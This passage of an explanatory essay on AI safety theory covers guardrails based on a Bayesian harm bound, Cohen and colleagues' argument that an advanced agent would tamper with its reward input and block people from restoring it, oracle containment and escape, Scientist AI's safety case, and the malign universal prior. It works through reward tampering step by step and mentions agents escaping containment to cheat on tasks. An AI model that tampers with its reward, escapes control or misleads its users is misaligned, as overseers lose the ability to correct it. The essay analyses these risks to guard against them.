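Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic hypothesis class, and finding the plausible set is even harder. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these calculations, but they leave open how to correct for the networks' errors. An agent that proposes many actions might learn which ones have risks that the guardrail underestimates.

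Someone also has to define harm. Two hypotheses can differ only in whether $H$ is true when harm occurs or when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both make the same predictions and their relative weights don't change. If the sensor misses some harm, the evidence favours the second hypothesis, because the data come from the sensor. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both in the plausible set until the first failure. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering.

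### Learning a goal from a reward signal

The same ambiguity is more dangerous in an agent that has to infer its goal from its rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent of this kind that plans in an unknown environment. Suppose the managers of a warehouse send the agent a high reward when they are satisfied with the stock. The agent might conclude that its goal is to keep the warehouse in good order, or to receive a high number at its input. Both hypotheses fit every reward so far, and Cohen and colleagues emphasise that no observation can refute the second.

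The agent can test the two hypotheses by feeding a 1 into its own input while leaving the warehouse unchanged. The test will favour the second hypothesis, because the agent's reward data are the numbers that reach its input. The agent then has a reason to keep the number at 1 and to stop anyone from restoring the original signal.

Such a test can be worthwhile even if the agent considers the second hypothesis very unlikely. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, the maximum reward is 1, and 1,000 steps remain after the test. If the second hypothesis is true, tampering earns an extra 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. If the first is true, the agent loses at most 0.6 during the test. The agent should run the test if the second hypothesis has a probability above about 0.15%. Like the tiger agent's listening, the test helps the agent make better choices later.

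University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. The agent would compete for these resources because it could always use more of them to protect the signal.

The argument as a whole needs several things to be true:

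- The agent has a model of where its reward comes from, and it chooses actions for their long-term reward, including the value of what it learns.
- The agent thinks of the second hypothesis, and its prior doesn't strongly favour the first.
- Testing the difference costs little under either hypothesis.
- Some available action would give the agent lasting control of the signal, and people could not prevent it.

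Critics have challenged the first assumption in particular. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether a trained system really optimises reward. In much of reinforcement learning, a training program uses the reward to adjust a network's parameters, and the network never receives the reward as an input. The network may then learn habits that earned reward without representing reward at all. Critics compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

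This objection weakens the argument that an agent would tamper with its reward, but it offers designers little reassurance, because a network that does not pursue reward may not pursue the intended goal either. Recent incidents do not settle whether agents pursue reward. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks. An agent that reasons about its reward signal might do this, but so might one that has merely learned in training that cheating works.

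The other assumptions depend more on the design. If tampering is a disaster with a loss of 100,000 under the first hypothesis, the agent in the example should test only if the second hypothesis has a probability above 99.6%. But the designers would have to teach the agent that tampering is this bad without letting it tamper.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including myopia, imitation of people, and risk aversion, and raise concerns about each. In the example, a myopic agent that cares only about its next reward would test only if the second hypothesis had a probability above 60%, but it would have no reason to work on long projects. An agent that maximised its worst case over both hypotheses would never test, since tampering could only lower its reward under the first hypothesis. As in the trap bandit, this caution would also keep it from learning things its designers might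 want it to know.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Designers could also avoid rewarding the system for what happens in the world by building one that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) explains that containing such a system is not enough, because even a perfectly contained system affects the world through its answers, and a skilled one might persuade people to release it. The paper assumes that the system will try to escape, and one of its designs lets the system choose only from a limited set of answers that people consider safe.

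*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that has no persistent goals and therefore no goal of escaping. It consists of a world-model, which generates causal theories to explain data, and an inference system, which uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It can only output probabilities, but it could still serve as a guardrail for other developers' agents.

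*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) makes a formal safety case for the predictor. The goal is for training to approximate the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, and the paper imposes two main requirements.

The first separates claims from facts. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the website made this statement. The predictor treats the truth of the statement as a latent variable and estimates its probability. This pushes the predictor toward explaining what people write rather than imitating their writing and the goals it expresses.

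The second requirement is consequence invariance: training must never favour a predictor because of what its forecasts cause. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step makes that forecast accurate, so a predictor could steer the number towards a target and still be accurate. If up and down are otherwise symmetrical, invariance requires mirror-image forecasts in mirror-image situations. Always steering towards +10 would break this rule, but always steering towards 0 would not, because 0 is its own mirror image.

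Training involves chance, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set threshold. They bound the probability of ending up with one:

$$\Pr(\text{the trained predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by their training score. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group is dangerous, and training can make them at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

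Those figures are illustrative, and the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on reasons to think that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would require them to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training directly favors such predictors. However, a neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so one error in how it represents harm could lower thousands of risk estimates at once. Errors that look coordinated may therefore be much more common than they would be if errors were independent.

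The case also assumes realizability, meaning that some causal model in the class is correct. It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which may miss a hazard if the data contain too little evidence of it. It does not cover misuse, hostile queries or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and do not yet have a complete algorithm for separating claims from facts.

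LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, is still working on the system. In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it plans to use for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). A small predictor may not be enough, since Bengio says a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*).

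### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Approximating the Bayesian posterior makes a predictor safe only if the posterior's predictions are safe to act on. Paul Christiano has argued that predictions from the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, may be unsafe even though nobody designed the prior to cause harm. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with further examples.

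1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. The universal prior does not penalise long running times, so a simulation can continue until intelligent life evolves in it.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out that people elsewhere might use the universal prior to make important decisions. They also want to influence those decisions.
3. A slightly longer program simulates the same universe and outputs the contents of one easily described place in it. That program is also a hypothesis in the prior, and the inhabitants can control its forecasts by controlling what is in that place.
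4. The inhabitants forecast the user's observations correctly, so their hypothesis keeps its weight. When an important decision depends on a forecast, they give whichever forecast will lead the user to do what they want.
5. Their hypothesis may have more weight than the true one. The true hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and also where in the universe the user's data come from. The inhabitants can save some of this description by concentrating on the data that matter for important decisions.

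Suppose the true hypothesis needs 100 bits to specify the laws and 150 to locate the data. The inhabitants' hypothesis needs 100 bits for their laws, 20 for the place they control and 100 to single out the user's data. It is 30 bits shorter, so it starts with about a billion times as much weight as the true hypothesis. The error bound for Solomonoff induction limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If the true hypothesis predicts each outcome with near certainty, the inhabitants can assign 99% probability to a false outcome four times and their hypothesis will still have more weight.

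One objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable, but the inhabitants live in a computable universe. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument requires that using the prior take more computing power than understanding it well enough to control it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. For example, someone can often predict what an exhaustive search will find without running it. Such gaps make the second step possible, but they don't show that the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to influence a particular user.

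Others doubt that a simple program can contain an intelligent reasoner, but the argument only requires the simulated universe to have simple laws, since reasoners can evolve over a very long run. The comparison of lengths in the fifth step is less secure, because nobody has calculated the lengths and they depend on the choice of universal machine. With a different machine, the true hypothesis could be the shorter one. Excluding hypotheses that contain reasoners would also exclude the true hypothesis, since it contains people.

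In its original form, the argument doesn't apply to a learned model with limited computation. A neural network performs far too little computation per forecast to simulate a universe until life evolves. A prior that penalises running time would also make such simulations less probable. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, a simulation of $2^{200}$ steps is penalised by 200 bits, although a true hypothesis that simulates our own universe would receive a similar penalty.

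A weaker version of the argument could still apply. Training might produce a network that contains a goal-directed reasoner without simulating how that reasoner evolved, because general reasoning is useful for prediction. If the reasoner forecast accurately during training and misled people later, developers could not tell from its training score. Critics reply that developers obtain predictors by fitting models to past observations, which does not require a reasoner with goals. The original argument does not establish how likely training is to produce such a reasoner, because it is about the lengths of programs and not how neural networks learn.

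The 2024 harm bound offers some protection against misleading hypotheses. The guardrail uses the highest estimate in the plausible set, so a hypothesis that understates the danger cannot lower the bound while the true theory remains in the set. But if the true theory needs 250 bits, its prior weight is $2^{-250}$, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller to keep it in the set. The set could then contain a vast number of hypotheses, some of which would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

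The 2026 safety case is weaker if the posterior itself favours theories involving a hidden reasoner. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad, neutral prior to give such theories little weight, and they assume that the exact posterior would be safe to use behind its guardrail. If that assumption is false, further training could make the predictor more dangerous by bringing it closer to the posterior.
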